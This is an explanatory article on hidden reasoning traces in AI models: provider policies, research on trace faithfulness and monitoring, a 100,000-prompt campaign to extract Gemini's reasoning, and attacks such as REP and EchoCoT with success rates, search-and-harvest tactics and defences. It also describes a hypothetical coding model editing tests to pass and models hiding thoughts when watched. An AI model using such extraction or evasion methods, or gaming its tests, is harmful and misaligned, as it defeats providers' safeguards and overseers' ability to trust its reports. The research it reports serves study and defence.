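# Extracting the hidden reasoning of AI models, and whether reasoning traces can be trusted as a safety signal

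## How reasoning models think in text, and what users are shown

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It is ordinary text that includes restated questions, sums, false starts and corrections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to reasoning models but don't show customers the trace. Customers can usually get a shortened rewrite, called a reasoning summary. The companies withhold the original, called hidden reasoning, partly so that rivals cannot train on it.

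Developers and auditors also read reasoning traces for signs that a model is cheating on a task or working towards something nobody asked for. Who can obtain hidden reasoning is a separate question from how useful it is as evidence, since a person could have a perfect copy of a trace and still learn little about what produced the answer.

### Tokens, and why written steps help

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rate of roughly 75 English words per 100 tokens. Microsoft's *understanding tokens* describes generation as a loop in which the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text so far, and uses the longer text as input for the next pick. A reasoning model generates its trace this way and then its answer, so the whole trace is part of the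 input when the answer begins.

Reasoning traces can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*. A sample bill in the guide lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only the other 162, or about 120 words.

What do the extra tokens buy? A network has a fixed number of layers, and one pass through them can perform only so many steps in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a theoretical paper, puts this as a bound: without a trace, the depth of the network caps the number of serial steps, while with T intermediate tokens the model can perform up to T of them. (The result assumes some well-known but unproved conjectures in complexity theory.)

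When a model writes out the steps of a long multiplication, its later tokens use the earlier ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to multiply, once with written steps and once without. With the steps it was nearly perfect, but without them it had difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. The researchers then changed a single number in the written steps. In 8493 × 7, the first digit gives 3 × 7 = 21, so the model had written a carry of 2. When they replaced the 2 with a 4, the model's product changed from 59451 to 59471, which is the result the wrong carry should produce.

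But the intermediate values a model writes out don't always affect its result. In another problem, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in a step that multiplied 7967 by 1. The next written digit changed as expected, but the result of the step did not. The model had apparently picked up a shortcut of copying the number whenever the multiplier is 1. Shortcuts like this made up the largest group of failed interventions. Zhu and colleagues also removed the words from the traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, and accuracy held up.

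*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that text can improve a model's answer without describing how the model reached it. On certain problems whose parts can be computed in parallel, models with suitable training did better when a row of dots preceded the answer than when nothing did. The dots gave the network more room to compute but did not describe the computation. The tasks were narrow and very different from the legal questions or software bugs that a commercial reasoning model might work on.

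### One problem, three texts

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The trace below is invented because no setting of Anthropic's service returns a real one. The summary and answer loosely follow the company's sample.

| Text | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Need the gcd of 1071 and 462. 462 goes in three times? 3 × 462 = 1386, too big. Twice then, 924, leaves 147. Now 462 by 147: 3 × 147 = 441, leaves 21. 147 is 7 × 21 exactly. So 21. Check: 1071 / 21 = 51, 462 / 21 = 22, nothing in common. Good. |
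| Reasoning summary | Apply the Euclidean algorithm. The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the divisor is 21. |
| Answer | The greatest common divisor is 21. To find it, divide the larger number by the smaller, then keep dividing by the remainder until nothing is left over. |

The summary omits the slip with 1386 and the check at the end, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the model went straight to 21 or corrected itself on the way. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. With the newer Claude models, customers get an empty field unless they request a summary.

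OpenAI also sends summaries only on request. Its published sample answers the question of what the capital of France is. The summary is a paragraph about keeping the reply short while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer that follows is six words long. Google returns summaries of what it calls the raw thoughts of its Gemini models, but charges for the full thoughts. All three companies also send the customer's software an encrypted form of the trace, to send back with later requests.

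The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought in a field next to the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. In a sample about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the customer can read the model's reasoning that it needs today's date before it can look up the forecast.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank what an overseer might see by its distance from the model's computation. The activity inside the network is closest, followed by the raw trace, the summary, and the explanation that the user reads in the reply. Each step away from the computation can lose hedges and corrections, or add coherence that the original lacked. They argue this for summaries but have not measured it, since their experiments used only internal activity and raw traces from models that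 anyone can download.

### Four texts that pass for the model's reasoning

The original trace is the text that the model generated before its answer. The trace was part of the input when the model generated the answer, so it could have affected the answer, while text written afterwards could not. It is conclusive evidence of what the model wrote, but whether it is also evidence of what the model computed has to be shown case by case. For example, the carry that made no difference to the result of 7967 × 1 was in an original trace.

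Extraction, in the strict sense, aims to make a model repeat its internal trace in its visible reply, producing a copied trace. The value of a copied trace depends on its accuracy, but outsiders have no original to compare it with. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) had the originals because they used open-weight models, whose internal traces anyone running them can record. They compared the trace a model generates for an ordinary question, the trace it generates when an extraction request accompanies the question, and the text it then displays.

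Lu and colleagues compared the texts using ROUGE-L, which scores overlap in wording and gives identical texts a 1. In their preferred set-up, the displayed text scored 0.48 against the internal trace from the same run, but only 0.29 against the trace from an ordinary run. The two internal traces scored 0.26 against each other, compared with 0.38 when the researchers simply asked the model to repeat its reasoning. Overlap scores are crude, and two ordinary runs on the same question can also differ in wording, but the extraction request seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the displayed text. If so, even a perfect copy would show how the model works when someone is trying to extract its reasoning, which may differ from how it works otherwise.

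A user who asks "how did you arrive at 21?" after seeing the answer gets an after-the-fact rationale. The model may no longer have access to the original trace at that point. DeepSeek, for example, leaves the trace of one exchange out of the input for the next unless the model used an outside tool. The model then has the question and the number 21, and it generates an account that fits both. It might write that it broke the numbers into primes, 1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, and multiplied the factors they share. That math is correct, but the trace above contains none of those steps, which is why a rationale is decent evidence that an answer can be defended but poor evidence of how the model reached it.

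A reconstructed trace is written by a different model from the one under study. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to take a question, an answer and, if available, a summary, and to generate a long trace that could have led from the question to the answer. In one example, it reconstructed a trace for a vector problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had solved. The reconstruction contains a "Hmm" and more than one "Wait", but nothing in the inputs shows that the real trace contained any hesitation.

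Zhang and colleagues could check their reconstructions against DeepSeek-R1's real traces, because that model shows them. In the more realistic version of the test, where the second model had learned from a much weaker model's traces, the reconstructions were about 5,000 tokens long, compared with about 6,100 for the real ones, and scored 53 out of 100 on shared tokens. Some of that overlap would occur without any recovery, because two solutions to the same problem share a lot of vocabulary. A general-purpose model with no special training scored 35, with far shorter texts. The researchers want texts that are useful for training and do not claim to recover the true trace. A reconstruction provides no evidence of what the original model computed beyond the answer and summary that the second model built it from.

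Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is called adversarial distillation when the teacher's developer has not given permission. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce example texts token by token. Here, each example is a reasoning trace with its answer. Reinforcement learning needs no example texts. The model makes attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A reconstructed trace can be enough for a company that wants a better student, but an auditor who wants to know why a model did something needs the original.

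### Faithfulness and monitorability

If an auditor has the complete, unedited trace, its usefulness depends on its faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reports the factors that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace, called a monitor, can use it to predict or detect a behaviour of interest. The monitor may be a person or a second model.

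Li and colleagues count a written step as faithful only if the network's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. For monitorability, they require a monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen, so a behaviour can be monitorable for one monitor and not for another.

Researchers often cannot observe a model's internal computation, so they also test faithfulness using its traces and answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor guesses how a model will answer an altered version of a question, first without the model's original trace and then with it. If the trace improves the guess, that is evidence that the trace is faithful. To test monitorability, the paper takes an intervention that changes the model's answer and checks whether a monitor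 that reads only the trace can detect the intervention's influence.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor. Suppose a coding model is asked to repair a program until its tests pass, but it edits the tests instead. Its trace contains the line "these tests are out of date, so I will update the expected values". Suppose experiments also show that the model makes the same edit to brand-new tests whenever the repair is hard. The trace is unfaithful because the stated reason did not influence the edit. A monitor that reads the trace will still catch the tampering, which is what the developer needed to know about.

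Li and colleagues had models answer factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor that read the reasoning traces correctly identified which answers had changed. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the traces may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, which leaves the faithfulness of the traces unverified but does not disprove it.

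Their other experiment had the opposite result. A model analysed computer code for security flaws, and there was some evidence, though not strong, that its written steps were connected to its computation. Suppressing an internal signal tied to spotting a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen signals. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a string in C, could sit inside a string and make the program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but two human reviews rejected it because the functions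 that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the copy cannot overflow the reserved memory that way.

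## OpenAI's o1 and the decision to hide the reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The full o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, an exam for strong high-school math students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, solved 12%. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited reinforcement learning, which had taught the model to correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. The announcement showcased o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems, but users got a summary instead when they gave the model their own problems.

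### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's main reason for hiding the chain of thought was monitoring. It wrote that a hidden chain of thought could let it "read the mind" of the model and watch, for example, for signs that it was manipulating a user. This requires the model to be free to write whatever it is thinking, so OpenAI said it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". If training penalised every trace that mentioned deceiving the user, the model might stop deceiving people or might only stop writing about it, and someone reading the traces could not tell which.

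A trace without that training may contain things that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want users to see them. It also said it had weighed user experience and "competitive advantage", but didn't elaborate on either. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies training their models on its work.

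In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that it "may wish" to monitor the traces in the future, on the assumption that they were faithful and legible. It was keeping that option open, not claiming to monitor them already.

OpenAI's statement that it did not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought is in some tension with the announcement's safety section, which says that the company integrated its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought and that this made the model safer. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules) and edge cases, OpenAI reported that the share of safe replies rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 93% for o1-preview. In *OpenAI o1*, an online discussion thread, one commenter welcomed the news that the trace was not trained to obey the content policy, since the model would then have no incentive to hide deceptive thoughts. Another said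 the two passages seemed to contradict each other, but suggested that OpenAI may have taught the model to reason about the rules without requiring the reasoning itself to obey them. If so, a trace full of references to the safety rules is partly a product of training, and a monitor should not be too reassured by it.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said that, to make up for some of them, it was teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

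### Warnings to users, and what developers lost

Soon after the release, OpenAI emailed some people who had asked o1 about its reasoning. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that the company told them it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" ("Strawberry" was o1's code name). PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes more of the message, in which OpenAI warned that users could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its name for the new models, if they committed further violations.

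Both articles draw on reporting by Ars Technica and on users' own posts. Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" triggered the warnings, while others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning in the chat after telling the model *not* to say anything about its reasoning trace. PC Gamer took this as strong evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. It does suggest a crude filter, but a handful of anecdotes isn't enough to establish the rule, and neither article gives the number of people warned.

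Marco Figueroa of Mozilla had been red-teaming the model, or attacking it to find its weaknesses. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* recounts his objection that his jailbreaks were research. OpenAI could hardly have known this from the prompts, because a researcher looking for a flaw may type the same thing as a person exploiting it. Landymore complained more broadly that the policy concentrates responsibility for aligning the model within OpenAI.

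Programmers who built products on o1 had a more practical objection. Willison called the policy "a big step backwards" because he could run a complex prompt without learning how the model had evaluated it. He also had to pay for the hidden reasoning. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for a suitable prompt, which would cost $1.50 at o1's price of $60 per million output tokens.

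TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how a reasoning trace can help a programmer find a fault. Its author compared o1 with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on messy data from the web and found o1 slightly better. But when R1 failed on one problem, its trace helped him see that the fault lay in the component that fetched the data, not in the model. o1 gave him a wrong answer and a vague outline of its reasoning. He concluded that R1 was the better model for real applications.

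### From showing to summarising

DeepSeek displayed all of R1's reasoning tokens, published the model, and sold access to it cheaply. On February 6, 2025, OpenAI began to show more detail about the reasoning of o3-mini, its newest model. "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post reproduced in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). The TechTalks author gave the model a file of noisy stock prices and asked what a monthly investment in seven technology companies would be worth. He could now see which stocks the model had picked out of the file and how it looked up each month's price. On this one problem, the fuller summary restored much of what he wanted from a trace.

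Anthropic went further that month by showing users the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the company argued that this would help people understand and check the model's answers. It also mentioned that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's thinking and its replies to identify possible deception.

Anthropic also listed several downsides to showing the trace, though copying by rivals was not among them. It had not applied Claude's character training to the trace, so the text could sound cold and might include wrong or half-baked ideas. The trace might not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, and attackers could study it to build better jailbreaks. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be shown might start to hide some of them.

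Google had removed Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts from its API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model, but left them visible in AI Studio, a website where developers try out prompts. Around its I/O conference in May 2025, Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries and added summaries to the API. AI Studio users had been relying on the raw thoughts, and one wrote in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that they had made him "feel like an engineer again" and that DeepSeek R1 was now more valuable to him than Gemini.

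Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that the summaries were "purely cosmetic", meaning that Gemini still reasoned in full and performed no worse. He added that very few people read the thoughts in the consumer app. But he accepted the developers' case and said Google could explore bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio. He could imagine them becoming a critical requirement as models do more of their work in the reasoning steps. Another reply from Google in *Massive Regression* conceded that the summaries lacked the depth needed for debugging.

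When Anthropic launched Claude 4 on May 22, 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning traces. Anthropic said in *Claude 4* that this was necessary only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to display in full. Customers who needed the raw text could ask its sales staff for a "Developer Mode". The company said it wanted to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025).

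### What each developer shows in late 2026

Anthropic no longer shows even short traces in full, and on several recent models it may refuse requests to reveal the internal reasoning in the reply. It labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the main reason for tightening the protection of encrypted traces. It adds that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Privacy is another reason, since traces can contain personal information that a customer who shares a log cannot see.

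OpenAI's position has moved less. It still offers only summaries, and Vercel, which gives programmers access to many developers' models, lists the same summary option for GPT-6 Astra. For some models, even the summary has come with conditions. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, explained that customers had to verify their organisation first and that o3 sometimes omitted the summary anyway. The company still looks for people who try to extract reasoning. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that OpenAI has systems to prevent distillation, and Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists extraction attempts among the warning signs those systems look for.

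Google had not reversed its decision by July 2026. That month, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers that no longer return readable traces. DeepSeek still returns the full trace, according to its documentation.

### Does monitoring require secrecy?

OpenAI's argument for hiding traces does not explain why keeping them out of training requires hiding them from customers. Training on a trace can change what the model writes, but showing the trace to a customer does not change the model, so a developer could publish traces in full and still keep them out of training.

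The missing step is probably that showing users the traces puts pressure on the developer to change them. Users will share screenshots of the ugly ones and complain, and the easiest remedy is to train the model to write nicer ones. Ratings could have the same effect by accident, if users who dislike a trace mark down the answer below it and the developer then trains on those ratings. These worries are reasonable, but a developer can decide not to train in response to complaints, and can collect ratings from people who see only the answer.

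Anthropic had tried the alternative with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving the trace out of the model's character training and showing it to users after warning them what to expect. In rare cases, where a trace touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons, Anthropic hid that part behind a short notice, though the model could still write it and Anthropic could still read it. The arrangement lasted only about three months, until Claude 4 replaced the model, so it was not much of a test. Still, when Anthropic later explained why it was guarding traces more closely, it cited distillation and privacy and did not claim that showing the reasoning to users had spoiled it.

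Hiding reasoning traces from the public only partly addresses the worry that a model will conceal its thoughts if it learns that others can see them, because the model could also learn that its developer reads the traces. OpenAI announced its interest in reading them on the day it released o1.

The risk of unsuitable content is a better reason for hiding traces from the general public than from programmers. OpenAI itself treats the two groups differently. Developers who run its open-weight gpt-oss models get the raw chain of thought for analysis and safety research, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells them not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. If programmers can be trusted with unfiltered text from gpt-oss, unsuitable content does not explain why programmers paying for o1 could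 not have it. Competition is a much better explanation, since a company that wants to keep its best model's methods to itself has to withhold the traces from paying customers too.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that the public is missing much. He told VentureBeat, in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, that R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem, and that most users can't make sense of such text. He suggested that a cynic might think OpenAI hid o1's traces so that nobody would notice how incoherent they were. He also questions whether traces reliably show how a model solves problems.

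If he is right, his point weakens OpenAI's case more than the programmers'. A programmer can check what a trace suggests, as the TechTalks author could by looking at the data his software had fetched. A developer that reads a trace for signs of manipulation often has nothing else to check it against. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention in their thinking, so monitoring that thinking couldn't support strong arguments about safety.

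Developers can also show a summary of the reasoning instead of showing or hiding all of it. Summaries handle unsuitable content fairly well, since a second model can leave it out without changing the original trace. They are much less useful for scrutiny, because the customer cannot compare the summary with the trace. In a February 2025 footnote, Anthropic raised the possibility of training a model to be truthful when asked about its reasoning, but not to reveal it by default and perhaps to refuse some requests. Outsiders would then have to rely on the model's own account, and would still need some way to test whether the training had worked.

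Releasing the traces later would address competition more directly. OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, and a rival would presumably gain less from their traces now than in 2024. OpenAI could publish traces from its own test problems, as it did on a small scale at launch, without exposing any customer's data. Researchers could then study how o1 reasoned, but their findings would come too late to help anyone who had depended on it.

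None of OpenAI's stated reasons rules out access for auditors. An auditor bound by contract can read raw traces without training a rival model on them, and is unlikely to be put off by an unpleasant passage. OpenAI's own monitoring would continue. But if OpenAI chooses the auditors, a researcher like Figueroa, who looked for flaws without being invited, may still get a warning email.

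## The 100,000-prompt campaign against Gemini

Customers who could no longer read Gemini's raw thoughts could still try to get the model to repeat them. On February 12, 2026, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts for this purpose. The tracker is Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly review of how hackers and others misuse AI. Google had noticed many attempts to copy its models during 2025. These attempts didn't require a break-in, because anyone with ordinary API access can send prompts and save the replies.

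### What Google published

Google's case study, only a few lines long, quotes one instruction, which told Gemini to keep its thinking in the main language of the user's input. The questions covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google inferred that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google wrote that its systems "recognized this attack in real time", lowered the risk and protected the internal reasoning traces.

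The quoted instruction is odd evidence of an attempt to extract anything. It concerns the language of the trace and doesn't ask Gemini to display it. A programmer building a Korean study app, who wanted summaries that Korean students could read, might write much the same thing. But Google's quotation starts partway through a sentence, so the rest of the prompt may have asked for the reasoning outright. The instruction also fits the motive that Google suggests, since a company training a Korean model would want Korean reasoning to go with its Korean questions. (Google does not name the languages.)

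Google did not identify who sent the prompts. It blamed attempts to copy its models in general on private companies and researchers around the world, a description that Futurism's *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission* called vague. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, by contrast, names the companies it accuses. Google's case study also leaves out how many accounts took part, how long the campaign lasted and which Gemini model it targeted.

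Google also did not publish a success rate. "Protecting internal reasoning traces" could mean that no trace got out, but "lowered the risk" is a weaker claim. Providers can measure this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers had an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

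Google is just as unclear about its countermeasures. It mentions defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's outputs perform worse, but does not say whether it used them in this case. 100,000 prompts is also a lot for a campaign that Google recognised in real time. Google's wording could mean that its systems flagged each prompt on arrival and kept replying without the raw reasoning, or that they recognised the campaign only after most of the prompts had gone through.

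All of this comes from Google's own account. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the publication as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. Google has an interest in showing that its defences work, though it claimed success only against "this particular attack". Later in 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers were rushing to distil the latest Gemini models.

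### Searching for a prompt and harvesting with it

Someone might send a model thousands of prompts to find a phrasing that makes it display its reasoning. They can reuse a few questions, and it hardly matters which, as long as they vary the wording around them and can tell which wordings work better.

Once someone finds a phrasing that works, they can harvest training data by attaching it to as many different questions as possible and saving the replies. They have no reason to change the wording, but each new question produces a new training example. A harvest should therefore appear in a provider's logs as one wording repeated across many questions, whereas someone still searching for a phrasing would probably try many wordings on the same few questions.

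Google's description fits a harvest better than a search. It quotes a single instruction and stresses the breadth of the questions, which a search would not need. This is only an inference, because Google did not say how many of the prompts contained the instruction or how much the rest of the wording varied. A campaign can also include both, and the one OpenAI reported against its own models in July 2026 looks like a search followed by a harvest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* recounts that OpenAI described a low volume of activity from July 1 and then a two-day surge in late July, when 16,000 requests followed an extraction pattern.

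Collecting many responses does not prove that the phrasing drew out Gemini's raw reasoning, either. The senders may have been wrong about what they were getting. They may also have been content with the answers and summaries that any customer receives, and treated the raw reasoning as a bonus.

Harvesting can be worthwhile even if the phrasing usually fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sends 100,000 prompts, each with a different question, and gets the real trace 2% of the time. It would collect 2,000 traces. At an average of 5,000 tokens each, they would total 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million English words. At 5 cents a prompt, the batch would cost $5,000, or $2.50 per trace.

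A 2% success rate is much less useful to someone who wants the reasoning behind one particular answer, because they would have to keep retrying. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 64% chance of at least one success, though in practice a question that fails once may be more likely to fail again. The company in the example doesn't need to retry because it doesn't care which 2,000 questions worked.

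However, the company has to separate real traces from fake ones. Suppose that in 10% of the 98,000 failures, Gemini makes up a long and convincing account of its reasoning. The company then has 11,800 texts that look like traces, and only 17% of them are real.

Across 100,000 prompts, a defence that cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2% would still let 200 traces through, and the attacker could get back to 2,000 by sending ten times as many prompts. Providers therefore need to limit volume as well as refuse extraction attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises companies that sell access to models to monitor that access for extraction patterns.

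### How closely displayed reasoning matches the hidden trace

Google published no success rate, so the best evidence on extraction by prompting comes from academics who attack open-weight models, whose internal traces they can record.

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues tested an extraction request called Reasoning Exposure Prompting (REP). Its prompts include worked examples that show the reasoning in the visible reply, and the model tends to continue the pattern. They compared the model's ordinary trace, its trace under REP and the displayed text, which can reveal two problems. The displayed text may differ from what the model wrote internally, or it may match closely even though the prompt has changed the internal reasoning.

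The overlap score of 0.48 mentioned earlier, between the displayed text and the internal trace from the same run, came from asking Qwen3-14B 500 questions. The score was only 0.13 when the researchers simply asked the model to repeat its reasoning. About 78% of the REP replies came in a usable form, compared with 96% for the simple request. The final answer matched the ordinary run's answer only 34% of the time with REP and 39% with the simple request, so the prompt may have disturbed the model somewhat.

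Results varied widely between models. When Lu and colleagues compared the full texts, the score was about 0.62 for both Qwen3-14B and Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B, but 0.26 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.19 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The text that gpt-oss-20b displayed averaged only about 200 tokens. Three models that generate text by a different method called diffusion produced nothing usable.

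A displayed text would overlap somewhat with the internal trace even without copying, so a score of 0.62 does not prove that the text is a copy. To test this, Lu and colleagues ran the same questions several times with the REP prompt and compared each displayed text with the trace from its own run and with those from other runs. A copy should be much closer to the trace from its own run. For Qwen3-14B, the scores hardly differed, at 0.197 for the same run and 0.181 for other runs.

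The researchers also tested whether the overlap score could match each displayed text to its internal trace, and it did so 33% of the time. With three traces to choose from, random guessing would do as well, but the paper does not give the number of runs. It also does not explain why the same-run score was so much lower here than in the main experiment. Still, these results are more consistent with a model that solves the problem again in its visible reply than with one that copies its hidden trace.

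REP scores higher on measures of meaning, but these measures are even worse at detecting copies. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini break each text into reasoning steps and match the steps that meant the same thing. The displayed text scored 0.98 out of 1 against the internal trace from the same run. But after the simple request to repeat, the displayed text scored 0.91 against the trace from a separate, ordinary run, which it couldn't have copied. If a math problem has one standard solution, a high score may mean only that the model used that solution both times.

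If a model improves after training on extracted text, that is weak evidence that the text is genuine, because invented reasoning may work about as well. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on several kinds of text derived from Qwen3-14B and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. It solved 71.0% before the training, 72.4% after training on the displayed reasoning, 70.3% after training on the real internal traces, and 72.0% after training on reconstructed traces written by a different model.

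Other tests gave a different order. On math from India's JEE entrance exam, the student scored 48.5% with the real traces, 33.5% with the displayed reasoning and 23.9% with the reconstructions. The real traces seem to have contained something the displayed reasoning lacked on this test. On the 2025 AIME, the student scored 20.0% with the reconstructions and 13.3% with each of the others, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

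### Near-verbatim copies

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) set a much stricter standard. It counted an extraction as successful only if its length was within 10% of the hidden trace's and at least 90% of the trace's tokens reappeared in exactly matching stretches of text.

Many services keep a model's trace in its input while the model uses an outside tool, so that it can continue where it left off. EchoCoT relies on this because it makes the trace possible to copy. REP instead prompts the model to give its reasoning and answer together.

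The study has separate search and harvest stages. In the search, a second model proposed instructions, tested them on small batches of questions, and revised them, using up to 540 questions for each target model. In the harvest, the researchers applied the best sequence of instructions, unchanged, to 360 new questions. The table shows how often each method met the standard on those questions.

| Target model | Direct request | REP | EchoCoT, written by hand | EchoCoT, after the search |
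|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0.3% | 36.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0.8% | 20.8% | 41.9% |

In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 21,106 tokens to solve a physics problem, and the extracted text was 21,109 tokens long. Only three of its 1,132 lines differed from the original, and only in mathematical notation. A model that solved the problem again would not reproduce 1,129 lines exactly, so the extracted text must be a copy.

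The frozen instructions also worked on question sets not used in the search. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced near-verbatim traces for 80% of a sample from MATH500, while Qwen3.5-Plus did so for only 12% of a sample from the JEE exam. Long traces were harder to copy, and DeepSeek's success rate fell to 32% for those over 16,000 tokens.

At a few exchanges for each of its 540 questions, the search took perhaps 2,000 requests, far fewer than the 100,000 prompts in the campaign against Gemini. This is further evidence that most of those prompts were part of a harvest, but it is weak evidence, because Gemini may be harder to crack than these models and whoever ran the campaign may have used a much less efficient search method.

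Reasoning summaries can make the search easier. Instructions found by a search guided only by length succeeded on 6.1% of questions for Qwen3.5-Plus. Success rose to 30.8% when the search also compared the extracted text with a summary. The researchers generated these summaries themselves to imitate those commercial services provide.

Qu and colleagues also tested defences on 100 questions. Adding a standing instruction not to reveal hidden reasoning cut the attacks' average success rate across the three models from 46% to 5%. A new search against the defended models raised it to about 10%, and to 29% on DeepSeek alone. A defence that stops one phrasing may not stop the next, which is a good reason to read Google's claim about "this particular attack" narrowly. Deleting the trace after the first use of a tool cut success to zero, but the researchers consider this impractical because models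 need their earlier reasoning to finish the task.

The two research groups got different results for REP. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues report overlap scores of 0.85 and 0.87 between the displayed and internal reasoning of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qu and colleagues ran REP on the related DeepSeek-V4-Flash and got 0.22. The models and set-ups differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the gap is a reason not to use one model's score to predict what will happen with another.

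### Copied or made up?

Outsiders can't see the hidden reasoning of a closed model such as Gemini, so they can't compare an extracted trace with the original. Qu and colleagues ran EchoCoT on three Gemini and two Claude models, and strengthened its instructions after the models resisted the original ones. The models then produced long texts that read like reasoning traces. The longest from Gemini 2.5 had 33,463 tokens, while Google's API reported a hidden trace of 32,948 tokens.

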